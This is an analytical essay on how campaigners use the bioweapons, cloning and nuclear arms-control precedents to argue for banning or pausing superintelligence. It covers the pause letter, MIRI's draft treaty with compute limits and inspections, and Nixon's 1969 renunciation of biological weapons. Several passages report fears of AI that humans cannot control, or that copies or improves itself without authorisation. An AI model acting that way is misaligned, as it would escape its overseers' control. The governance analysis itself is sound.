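# Bioweapon, cloning and nuclear precedents in the case for banning superintelligence

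## What is being asked for, and what can a precedent show?

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies have said they intend to build it. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and some politicians have asked governments to stop them, either for a time or until certain conditions hold. A common argument is that humanity has turned down dangerous technologies before, and the usual examples are biological weapons, human cloning and nuclear arms. How much those cases prove depends on what happened in them and on what people want governments to do about AI, which varies a good deal.

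### Pause, prohibition and treaty

A pause is a halt for a limited time. The best-known request for one is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The laboratories were to use the time to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the letter did not call for a halt to all AI research or to the use of systems already on the market.

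The laboratories carried on. Training is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants the development of superintelligence halted, reports in its *Summary* (2026) that GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and that there were about 30 such models by 2025.

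A prohibition is a rule against developing something at all. It can be permanent, or it can be conditional, meaning that governments may lift it once stated conditions are met. The main example of a conditional prohibition is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025 and reported that day in Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). In a single sentence, the signatories ask for a prohibition that would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, along with "strong public buy-in". The institute later counted more than 134,000 signatories.

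The scientific condition is stricter than it may look at first. It asks for agreement that superintelligence *will* be built safely, which takes in the conduct of whoever builds it, and not merely that safe construction is possible in principle. (The same demand came back in March 2026 in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which trade unions, religious groups and AI campaigners endorsed. There, in the text that Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* reproduces, "will" has become "can".)

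The statement separately requires public consent, so even a system that every expert thought controllable would stay forbidden if people did not want it. This makes sense because the worries listed above the statement include economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties as well as extinction, and even a fully controlled superintelligence could put everyone out of work.

The sentence does not specify who would judge whether either condition holds, or how to measure "broad" or "strong". The organisers did offer some evidence about public opinion. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's account of the launch, reports a US poll in which 64% of respondents thought that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the present state of unregulated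 development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president at the time, inferred that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The 5% figure does not support that claim, because someone may dislike the lack of regulation, or have no opinion, without opposing the race. If public buy-in is to be a legal condition, somebody will have to decide how to word the question put to the public.

Some signatories would not call this a ban. According to Hardin, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. It still differs from an ordinary safety rule, which a company can satisfy by showing a licensing office that its own product is safe. No company can meet the statement's conditions alone, because they depend on what scientists and the public at large come to think.

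Ordinary regulation usually lets a product exist and corrects its faults as they come to light. Supporters of prohibition think this would fail for superintelligence, because people could not control a system so much more capable than themselves, and the first failure could leave no chance to correct it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that bans are not usually the best way to handle dangerous technologies. They make an exception for superintelligence, arguing that nobody, including regulators, knows how to make such a system hold to human values.

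Their paper is MIRI's draft treaty. A treaty has to settle which states are bound, what they must stop doing, who checks, and what happens to a state that cheats, all of which a one-sentence appeal can leave open. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries join. Members would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor runs above 10²². They would move every sizeable cluster of AI chips into supervised facilities and restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. Scher and colleagues expect the halt could last for decades. Their suggested conditions for ending it are more detailed than the statement's, and include strong controls on misuse and a field of safety research with a record of success over many years.

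The draft treaty's upper limit on training runs is less than a tenth of the computation that went into GPT-4. It would therefore forbid runs far smaller than ones that companies completed years ago without producing superintelligence. The limit is this low because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given while the draft was in preparation, compares the situation to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. People could go on using existing models, but the ban would have to start well short of superintelligence. An advocate who appeals to history therefore has to find a precedent for this wider set of restrictions.

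A single law can also combine these measures. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarises a bill they introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill would ban superintelligence, pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and make it US policy to seek international agreements. Its definition of superintelligence is broader than most, since it includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Fortune's *It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026) reported that the ban would be permanent and the pause temporary, and that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

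In the same week, leaders were arguing about AI at the UN General Assembly. Finland and Norway led a group of 22 states in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) responded as president of the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2025 statement. He asked every country for licensing, for liability that reaches company executives, and for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. At least on this occasion, the institute was asking mostly for fairly ordinary regulation, with one narrower prohibition, and other industries already operate under such rules.

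### The older cases

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) forbids the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It came into force in 1975, now has 189 member states, and was the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, according to the page *Biological Weapons Convention* from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. No binding worldwide treaty bans reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby that is a genetic copy of an existing person. The existing bans consist of many national laws, some regional rules and a non-binding UN declaration of 2005, as Langlois (2017) recounts in *The global governance of human cloning*. Nuclear arms control is a group of agreements that includes the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and a series of US–Russian limits on strategic arms. The NPT has limited the spread of nuclear weapons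 since 1970 while allowing peaceful nuclear technology. The last of the US–Russian limits expired in February 2026, as Lewis and Stein (2026) discuss in *(Just Like) New START is Over*.

These are quite different legal objects. Only the BWC is a binding prohibition that applies equally to every state that joins.

### Three uses of a precedent

People who cite such cases may be claiming only that a ban is possible, that an older agreement is a good model for drafting a new one, or that a new ban would work because the old one did. Speakers often move between these claims without noticing, and evidence that is enough for one can be far too little for another.

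The Montreal Protocol, which Scher mentions, illustrates the difference. It banned CFCs, a family of industrial chemicals, to protect the ozone layer. Suppose campaigners now want a treaty against some other industrial gas and cite the Montreal Protocol in support.

Advocates who only want to show that a treaty banning superintelligence is possible need only point out that governments once agreed to ban CFCs, a profitable product with a market that Scher puts at around $10 billion at the time. Whether anyone complied hardly matters for this purpose. The agreement is a counterexample to the claim that states never outlaw something industry depends on, but not to the narrower claim that they never outlaw something worth a hundred times as much.

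To draft new rules, the campaigners also have to know how the old clauses operated and whether the new problem is similar enough for them to work again. Rules about factory output could carry over with little change if a dozen chemical plants make all of the new gas, but they wouldn't help if the gas escapes from millions of farms, however well they worked against CFCs.

To predict from the CFC treaty that a ban on the new gas would work, the campaigners would have to show that CFC production fell, that the treaty caused the fall (cheaper substitutes might have caused most of it anyway), and that the same causes would operate on the new gas. A critic needs to refute only one of these claims. A ban that failed completely would count against the prediction, but it would still prove that bans can be passed, and its text might contain a usable clause.

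MIRI's drafters, Scher and colleagues, attach notes on precedent to the articles of their draft treaty. They caution that precedent is valuable because it shows that the plan "can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". Earlier agreements, they explain, show that similar mechanisms are politically and practically feasible, but don't guarantee the intended result in a new field. The drafters give separate reasons, often specific to AI, for expecting this treaty to work.

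For example, MIRI borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. These are short-notice visits to a site where one party suspects another of cheating. The convention is good evidence that states will agree to such visits, but whether inspectors would find a hidden data centre depends on how easy data centres are to detect. Scher argues that their size and electricity use would make them detectable, but admits that the answer is unclear for smaller sites.

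"Feasible" also needs qualifying, because Scher and colleagues say plainly that the political will for their treaty does not exist today. The older agreements show that states have accepted measures of this sort under some circumstances, which may have been more favorable. In the talk, Scher lists several differences, including that governments own nuclear weapons whereas private companies build AI, and that AI is not yet universally seen as dangerous in the way that chemical and biological weapons are. However, a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over rivals, while a superintelligence that nobody can control would destroy its owner along with everyone else. Any government that believes this ought to find superintelligence easier to give up.

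The caveat is hard to keep to. Scher warns the audience not to hear the precedents as "We totally know how to do this", but moments later says that "we know how to do arms control" and need to apply it here. MIRI's plain-language summary of the treaty goes further, stating that "the international community knows how to solve this kind of problem". That is close to a prediction, and a list of earlier treaties is not enough to support it.

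A prediction is also harder to support here than in the chemical example, because supporters of prohibition set a high standard for success. The NPT generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear-armed states lower than it might have been, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired the weapons without signing, and North Korea did so after leaving. Most people would call that a partial success. Scher and colleagues, however, hold that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once", and the NPT has missed that standard four times. To address this, their proposed agreement goes further than the NPT and requires members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent development in countries outside the agreement. This may well be the right clause, but the NPT's record cannot show that it would hold, because the NPT does not contain it.

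If the goal is only to delay superintelligence, the precedents don't need to be as strong. Scher and colleagues think that even a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, though it might not be enough. For that goal, a treaty that slowed the spread of a weapon without stopping it is a fairly encouraging precedent.

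## Which past bans do advocates cite, and what do they claim for them?

The argument predates today's AI companies. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* magazine called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy feared that the products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might one day copy themselves and spread beyond anyone's control. He saw no workable defence and concluded that people should give up some lines of research altogether, which he called "relinquishment".

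Joy cited the US decision to abandon biological weapons, without waiting for any other country, as evidence that people could give up a dangerous technology. He attributed the decision to self-interest. Germ weapons take enormous effort to invent, but a hostile state or terrorist group can then copy them easily, so a country that invents them creates new threats to itself. In his account, this choice then became international law through the BWC and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC).

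Joy mainly claimed that relinquishment is possible, but his explanation also gives a government a reason to stop even if it trusts nobody. An advanced AI model is likewise expensive to train but easy to copy, so a government that expected its model to be stolen could stop for the same reason, though one confident of keeping its lead probably wouldn't.

Joy used nuclear weapons as his example of failure. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy at the UN, but the proposal was never adopted, and by 1949 the Soviet Union had its own bomb. Shortly before Joy wrote, the US Senate had also rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests. Advocates today tend to cite nuclear arms control as a success, but Joy, who made the first prominent version of the argument, used the same history as a warning.

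Joy acknowledged the weaknesses in his comparison. Governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for sale. He thought enforcement would need a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, on an unprecedented scale, and that people would resist the loss of privacy and trade secrets. This was an odd model, because the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system. The technology news site The Register (2000) considered the suggestion not very practical. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, published a rebuttal that October, *Promise and Peril* (2000). He argued that the developments Joy feared were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

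### Is technology inevitable?

Later advocates often cite precedents to answer Kurzweil's claim. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gave the fullest answer three months before the pause letter. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists technologies that she guesses have substantial economic value, but that people have developed or adopted far more slowly than they could have, out of concern for safety or ethics. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning and the genetic modification of humans.

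She also lists nuclear, biological and "maybe chemical" weapons, but adds that perhaps these just aren't useful. If she is right, the weapons treaties are much weaker evidence than they seem, because a state's willingness to give up a weapon it has little use for doesn't show that it would give up one it badly wants.

Human genetics interests her more. As far as she knows, countries have barely pursued it, even though it would make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back. When someone in China used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies, the authorities imprisoned him. This is decent evidence that countries can show restraint without a treaty, but it gives treaty drafters no clauses or inspection system to copy.

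Another of Grace's cases is uncomfortable for advocates. She reports that US regulators forbade human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She includes the case because it shows that authorities do hold back valuable technology. It also shows that doing so can cause terrible harm, so a precedent may prove that a ban is possible and still be an argument against one.

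Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than most people think. She notes that Alexander Fleming saw mould killing bacteria in 1928, and that nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. But this was a case of neglect rather than refusal, and a ban on superintelligence would have to hold while companies and governments were actively trying to build it.

### The footnote in the pause letter

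In the letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute made the historical argument in two sentences: "Society has hit pause on other technologies" with potentially catastrophic effects, and "We can do so here." A footnote offers four examples, without discussion:

- human cloning
- human germline modification, which means changing genes in a way that later generations inherit
- gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus or bacterium new abilities, such as spreading more easily, in order to study it
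- eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children

Here advocates claim only that society is able to stop, which is the easiest of the three uses to support, but their examples are mixed. Cloning has no binding worldwide ban, and the Chinese case shows that at least one scientist crossed the germline boundary. The US government stopped funding some gain-of-function experiments in 2014, but it never banned the research generally, and it resumed funding in 2017 under a new review procedure. Governments practised eugenics before they gave it up, and some thirty US states passed compulsory sterilisation laws. Eugenics is a precedent for abandoning something after it has done great harm, whereas people who want to halt AI hope to act before the harm occurs.

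The list also mixes temporary pauses with permanent rejections. Better safety protocols wouldn't satisfy opponents of eugenics, for example. Gain-of-function research is the only item that governments halted while planning to resume it, so it is the weakest example of a ban but the closest to what the letter asked for.

### Asilomar

Nine days later the Future of Life Institute published answers to common questions, including "Have we really done something like this before?" The answer cites the 1975 Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA and doesn't mention any of the four technologies in the footnote.

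Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms, worried about its hazards and halted some of their own experiments. At the Asilomar conference, leading scientists and government experts agreed to prohibit certain experiments and wrote rules for conducting the rest safely. The institute credits the conference with "huge progress in biotechnology" and suggests that stepping back can build trust between scientists and society, and so speed up later research.

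Asilomar matches the letter much better than the footnote does. The letter asked laboratories to stop, write shared safety rules and then resume work, and scientists did roughly that at Asilomar. The institute was therefore using Asilomar as a model and, to a lesser extent, predicting that a pause's benefits would make up for the delay.

There are good reasons to doubt the prediction. The scientists who paused recombinant DNA work were stopping their own experiments, whereas the pause letter came mostly from people outside the leading laboratories, which ignored it. The biotechnology industry barely existed in 1975, so few companies stood to lose money. The experts at Asilomar could also sort experiments by how dangerous they seemed and set precautions for each group, which advocates of a ban say nobody can yet do for superintelligence.

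Asilomar is almost a counterexample for anyone who wants a halt lasting decades, because it ended with researchers going back to work under rules that experts had written in a few days. A company that prefers ordinary regulation could cite it just as easily.

### Tegmark in Washington and Lisbon

Max Tegmark, who led the institute at the time, chose different precedents for different audiences. In October 2023 the US Senate invited him to a forum on AI and innovation. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (Tegmark, 2023), he reminded senators that Congress had created the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration, and that air travel and the pharmaceutical industry had flourished under them. The statement does not mention bioweapons or cloning.

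Tegmark took a model from these agencies, in which developers must prove that a powerful system is suitable before they may deploy it. The model includes a ban on superintelligence, which he defined as AI that humans cannot control. He asked that nobody receive a licence to develop it, at least until there is certainty about adequate safeguards. Drug regulators do reject drugs, but they judge each one on evidence about that drug, so the Food and Drug Administration is a weaker precedent for refusing a whole class of products before anyone has made one.

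Tegmark's cautionary example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. He thought better oversight could probably have prevented the accident, which led to more than 30 years in which the United States authorised no new nuclear power plants. He regretted the loss of clean energy and wanted AI to avoid a similar halt. But Grace also lists nuclear power among the valuable technologies that people have held back. Seen that way, the episode is better evidence than anything in the pause letter's footnote that a rich country can stop expanding a valuable industry for decades. It wasn't a clear case of refusal, though, because costs also played a part and existing plants kept running.

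A year later, Tegmark argued at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, that governments should treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) like banned technologies such as human cloning and bioweapons, as Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* reported. He described AGI as smarter-than-human AI that can do virtually any task. He wanted people to build "tool AI" instead, meaning systems for particular jobs such as curing diseases.

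Tegmark used cloning to argue that one part of a field can be banned while its good uses continue. He said nobody would believe that vaccines depend on leaving all biotechnology unregulated, including cloning, and that people should be just as sceptical of the claim that useful AI tools depend on unregulated AGI. His argument doesn't depend on whether the cloning bans worked.

The comparison is fair as a reply to people who say that any restriction would deprive society of all the benefits. It is less convincing as a guide to what to ban. Work on vaccines doesn't bring anyone nearer to a cloned baby, whereas a single large training run can improve an AI system at medicine, programming and AI research at once. MIRI evidently sees this difficulty, since its proposed treaty limits training runs in general, not just those with alarming purposes.

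Nextgov also reported a plan in which the United States and China would first adopt enforceable safety standards at home, then lead a global push to stop AGI development in places such as North Korea. Cloning is not a precedent for the second step, because no group of powerful states has ever organised to stop others from cloning people.

### Choosing not to, and being unable to

In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Anthony Aguirre (2023), Tegmark's colleague at the institute, began with a list much like the one in the pause letter: human cloning, germline engineering, eugenics and advanced bioweapons. He described these as technologies that humanity "has either chosen not to develop, or chosen to cease advancing". He was arguing against the assumption, common in AI policy, that AI will keep advancing whatever anyone does.

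In 2025 he expanded the essay under a new title, *Keep the Future Human*, and said more about how a ban would work, using nuclear technology as a comparison. He wrote that large amounts of computing power are "like enriched uranium" because they are scarce, expensive and hard to produce, so governments could control AI by controlling its hardware. He thought AI chips would be even easier to manage than uranium because manufacturers can build security features into them.

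Aguirre still cites cloning, in a footnote. Armies of cloned or genetically engineered supersoldiers are probably feasible, he writes, but no military has developed them. He stresses that militaries chose not to and that nobody prevented them. He admits that the track record of stopping major powers from developing a technology they strongly want "isn't great".

Aguirre's plan therefore requires the United States and China each to decide independently that they do not want superintelligence. A treaty would come only after that, mainly to reassure each country that the other wasn't secretly going ahead. The precedents show that states sometimes make such a choice, but they do nothing to bring it about, so Aguirre relies on persuading governments that nobody could control a superintelligence.

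Supersoldiers are an imperfect example even of voluntary restraint. A cloned soldier would take about 18 years to grow up and might be no better than a carefully chosen recruit, so Grace's doubt about weapons applies here too. Militaries may never have wanted cloned soldiers. Superintelligence would be far more tempting to any government that believed it could stay in charge.

### The Red Lines call

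The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) cites the longest list of precedents, though it does not ask for a ban on superintelligence. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage the campaign, which appeared during the UN General Assembly that September. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that people must never do with it. The organisers deliberately leave the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats, but they suggest forbidding AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, and forbidding anyone to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, among other rules. A rule against unauthorised self-improvement might well block one route to superintelligence, but a developer could obey all of these rules and still try to build it by other means.

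The campaign has more than 300 prominent signatories, including Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the organisation that enforces the CWC. In their FAQ, the organisers argue that international red lines are possible. They say states negotiated the NPT and the BWC at the height of the Cold War, which they see as proof that even hostile rivals can work together.

Advocates cite these treaties to answer the objection that the United States and China are too hostile to agree on anything. The counterexample works, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to both the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) while they had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other. But placing the agreements at the height of the Cold War overstates the hostility, since relations were improving when the NPT opened for signature in 1968 and the BWC in 1972. China,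 the rival that matters most for AI, didn't join the NPT until 1992.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* uses its other precedents for several different purposes:

- The CWC created a verification body, which has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The organisers added this example after the launch. It fills a gap, because the BWC has no inspectors, though the word "declared" leaves out anything that a state managed to hide.
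- The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017 show that smaller states and campaigners can produce binding treaties even when the strongest military powers refuse to join.
- The Montreal Protocol averted an environmental disaster.
- The UN declaration on human cloning of 2005 established what the organisers call a "crucial global norm".

The landmine and nuclear-ban treaties are the least reassuring precedents. No state with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 nuclear-ban treaty, so it has not directly eliminated any warheads. A ban on superintelligence that left out the United States and China would not cover most of the companies able to build it. Smaller states might still use such a treaty to build pressure, which is a sensible goal for a campaign, but that falls well short of an effective ban.

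The organisers also overstate their case by writing that humanity has "consistently" come together to make binding rules when inaction would be catastrophic. The cloning declaration isn't binding. A list of successes can't establish consistency, because it leaves out the times states failed to agree, such as the 1946 attempt at international atomic control that Joy described.

In the FAQ, after arguing that agreement is possible, the organisers propose enforcement by an impartial body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The IAEA is a reasonable model for an inspectorate, but its inspectors mostly track nuclear material, which is physical and measurable. Inspectors could not check in the same way whether an AI system would break a rule against manipulating people.

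### Nuclear weapons as a warning and as a promise

The *Statement on Superintelligence* came out a month after the Red Lines call and cites no precedent. The Future of Life Institute's short introduction covers only the dangers and the number of people who oppose a rush. The signatories' comments that Hardin collected for the press release don't mention a past ban either, even though one commentator, Jon Wolfsthal, worked on nuclear policy in the White House. The omission may have been tactical, since signatories with very different politics could agree on a single sentence more easily than on the lessons of the Cold War. Because the statement relies on the risks and not on precedents, finding fault with the precedents does not weaken it.

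Des Browne, a signatory and former British Defence Secretary, later set out his own reasons in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI. Although he has spent much of his career on nuclear disarmament, he doesn't cite any treaty as evidence that a ban would work.

Browne is more interested in how the nuclear age began. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the scientists feared that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated that the danger was extraordinarily small (Joy's essay gives a figure of three in a million) and went ahead. By contrast, he writes, leading AI scientists say that no known method would let people control a system more intelligent than themselves. He adds that a nuclear weapon is a tool that cannot improve itself or resist being switched off, and that even with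 such weapons under human command, the world has escaped disaster partly by luck.

Browne uses history to argue that a ban is necessary. He does not use it to show that a ban is possible, to offer a model or to predict success. He argues that states might accept a ban because no government gains from a technology that would strip it of its power. He wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence on its own soil first and then gather a coalition.

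In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Andrea Miotti (2026), the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a "trust but verify" regime like the one for nuclear weapons. He argues that advanced AI, like nuclear weapons, depends on a large industrial process that outsiders can trace. He concedes that this may be true for only a few more years, because better algorithms and chips could shrink the process until nobody can monitor it.

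To critics who say that Washington has no appetite for such a treaty, Miotti replies that people said the same of nuclear non-proliferation, and "there has been no nuclear detonation in conflict since 1945". This comes close to a prediction, and it doesn't follow from the nuclear record. Non-proliferation is about who *has* the weapons, and four states have acquired them in spite of the NPT. The long absence of nuclear war probably owes much to deterrence, in which each side keeps its weapons and threatens to use them. Miotti himself describes "trust but verify" as the way states have handled deterrence, although the phrase belongs to arms reduction. A ban on superintelligence has to stop anyone from building it, so it would have failed if several countries built it, even if none of them used it.

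Miotti sometimes uses comparisons other than nuclear weapons. The notes to a February 2026 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, mention tobacco regulation. Tobacco is still sold almost everywhere, so it is hardly a precedent for prohibition, but it may offer lessons about industry lobbying.

### Who cites what

| Document | Date | Precedent | Claim |
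|---|---|---|---|
| Joy's essay in *Wired* | April 2000 | US renunciation of bioweapons, BWC, CWC | Possible: states can give up a weapon out of self-interest |
| Grace | December 2022 | Cloning, human genetics, weapons, nuclear power and others | Possible: people often hold back valuable technology |
| Future of Life Institute, pause letter | March 2023 | Cloning, germline modification, gain-of-function research, eugenics | Possible: society has paused before |
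| Future of Life Institute, FAQ | March 2023 | Asilomar | Model for a pause, and a hint that it would speed up later progress |
| Tegmark, Senate statement | October 2023 | Aviation and drug regulation, Three Mile Island | Model for licensing |
| Aguirre | 2023, expanded 2025 | Cloning, eugenics, bioweapons; later also uranium | Possible if states choose it; model for controlling hardware |
| Nextgov on Tegmark in Lisbon | November 2024 | Cloning, bioweapons | Model for banning one part of a field |
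| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | September 2025 | NPT, BWC, CWC, Montreal Protocol, cloning declaration and others | Possible between rivals; model for inspections |
| Future of Life Institute, superintelligence statement | October 2025 | None | None |
| RUSI, by Browne | 2026 | The first atomic test, nuclear near-misses | Warning only |
| Miotti | June 2026 | Nuclear non-proliferation and verification | Model, and close to a prediction |

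Speeches and open letters seem to favour cloning and bioweapons as precedents, while people who draft treaties favour nuclear and chemical agreements. For example, when Scher presented MIRI's treaty proposal, he began with the nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, then discussed the NPT, and then biological and chemical weapons. The draft treaty takes its challenge inspections from the CWC.

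But the pattern has many exceptions. Browne and Miotti wrote for the public, and both relied on nuclear history. Tegmark's Senate statement fits neither half of the pattern. Scher's presentation was a talk, so format can't determine the choice of precedent. The preference for cloning may also be largely one organisation's habit, because the pause letter, Aguirre's essay and Tegmark's Lisbon speech all came from the Future of Life Institute. Apart from these, only Grace and the Red Lines organisers cite cloning.

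Advocates choose a precedent largely according to the objection they are answering. They can cite human cloning to someone who thinks people always build whatever they can, because it is a familiar example of something people could perhaps do and mostly haven't. Cloning doesn't help when someone asks how the United States would know what China was doing, and for that advocates need treaties with inspectors. Questions about verification have become more pressing as advocates have turned from AI laboratories, which the pause letter addressed first, to governments.

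States held back from cloning even though there were no inspections, but they may have had little desire to do it. They built elaborate inspections for nuclear weapons, but the major powers kept their arsenals. The CWC combines a complete ban with an inspectorate, so it is the closest in form to what supporters of a ban on superintelligence want. Joy mentioned it in passing, and of the later public statements in the table, only the Red Lines FAQ uses it as a precedent.

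## What did the ban on biological weapons achieve?

The BWC, unlike the CWC, has no inspectors. Its history appeals to opponents of superintelligence mainly because it began with President Nixon giving up a working biological arsenal in 1969, without waiting for any rival to do the same. Nixon said that germ warfare might have uncontrollable consequences. Fifty years later, the Future of Life Institute gave its annual award to Matthew Meselson, a biologist who did much to bring about that decision.

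### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

Meselson, who taught at Harvard, spent the summer of 1963 at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He visited Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons centre in Maryland, and asked an officer why the country wanted such weapons. The officer said they would be far cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson thought this was a good reason not to have them, because the United States could already afford nuclear weapons and had little to gain from developing a cheap alternative that poorer countries could copy. In 2000, Joy gave much the same explanation of the American decision to give up biological weapons.

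Meselson made his case to officials for years. In 1969 he gained a listener in the White House when Henry Kissinger, whom he knew from Harvard, became President Nixon's national security adviser. That September Meselson privately circulated a 13-page paper on the Geneva Protocol of 1925, a treaty against using chemical and biological weapons in war, which the United States had signed but not ratified. The paper is included in the Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*.

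The government had other reasons to review its chemical and biological weapons programmes. According to the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a collection of official papers, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for an immediate review of both. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), which followed, attributes the public controversy partly to accidents in testing, transport and storage, and partly to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. (In March 1968 thousands of sheep had died in Utah after the army tested nerve gas nearby.) It also acknowledges that the United States had never had a fully developed policy on either kind of weapon. According to the minutes of an NSC Review Group Meeting (1969), Kissinger discussed the options on 30 October with the State and Defense Departments,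 the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep a biological arsenal.

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States, including those that incapacitate rather than kill, and confined future research to defensive work such as immunisation. He said that germ warfare "has massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics.

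People who want to ban superintelligence use the same reasoning when they argue that nobody should want a technology its owner cannot control. But Nixon's explanation does not fit the arsenal he gave up very well. American weapon designers had mostly chosen germs that do not spread easily from person to person, such as those that cause anthrax and tularaemia, partly to confine an attack to its target. Few of these could have started a global epidemic. Nixon may have meant germ warfare in general, since an enemy could choose smallpox, but fear of losing control was probably not the deciding reason.

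Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled him giving a blunter explanation in private. Nixon said that the United States would never use germs, and that it would respond with nuclear weapons if anybody used them on Americans.

The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which carried out the decision, supports Safire's version. It required officials to stop treating chemical and biological warfare as one subject and to refer instead to a "Chemical Warfare Program" and a "Biological Research Program". Nixon kept the chemical weapons to retaliate if an enemy used its own. Armies had used gas on a large scale in the First World War, so commanders knew roughly what it could do. Biological weapons were less familiar, and the United States already had nuclear weapons for killing whole populations.

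Nixon showed that a government can give up a weapon while a hostile rival may still be building it. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence are right to find this encouraging. But Nixon could do it because he had stronger weapons in reserve, and a government that gives up superintelligence has no stronger AI to rely on instead.

### What the treaty forbids

In 1968 Britain proposed negotiating a ban on biological weapons separately from one on chemical weapons, which diplomats expected to be harder. The Soviet Union at first refused, then changed its mind in 1971 and agreed on a text with the United States. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975 (UNODA). By then the United States had destroyed its stockpile.

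In Article I, members promise never to make, obtain or keep germs or toxins (poisons made by living things) if the kind or the amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this a general purpose criterion, which means that it bans things by their intended purpose instead of listing them.

Botulinum toxin shows how the rule works. Doctors may legally inject minute amounts to relax muscles. Iraq produced thousands of litres, more than any health service needs, and put some into bombs. Similarly, a laboratory that tests anthrax vaccines may keep a few vials of the bacterium but could not justify several tonnes. Article I is stricter about bombs, sprayers and other equipment designed to deliver these agents for hostile purposes, which it forbids in any quantity.

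The article also covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", which closed a loophole. After Nixon's announcement, some American officials wanted to keep toxins, or at least those that chemists could make without living organisms. Meselson circulated another paper opposing this in January 1970, and Nixon renounced all toxin weapons the next month.

Because Article I is a rule about purposes, it does not go out of date the way a list of agents would. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that in August 2026 the chairman of talks on strengthening the treaty mentioned reports that people had used AI to design viruses unknown in nature. Article I would forbid making such a virus as a weapon, although nobody in 1972 could have listed it.

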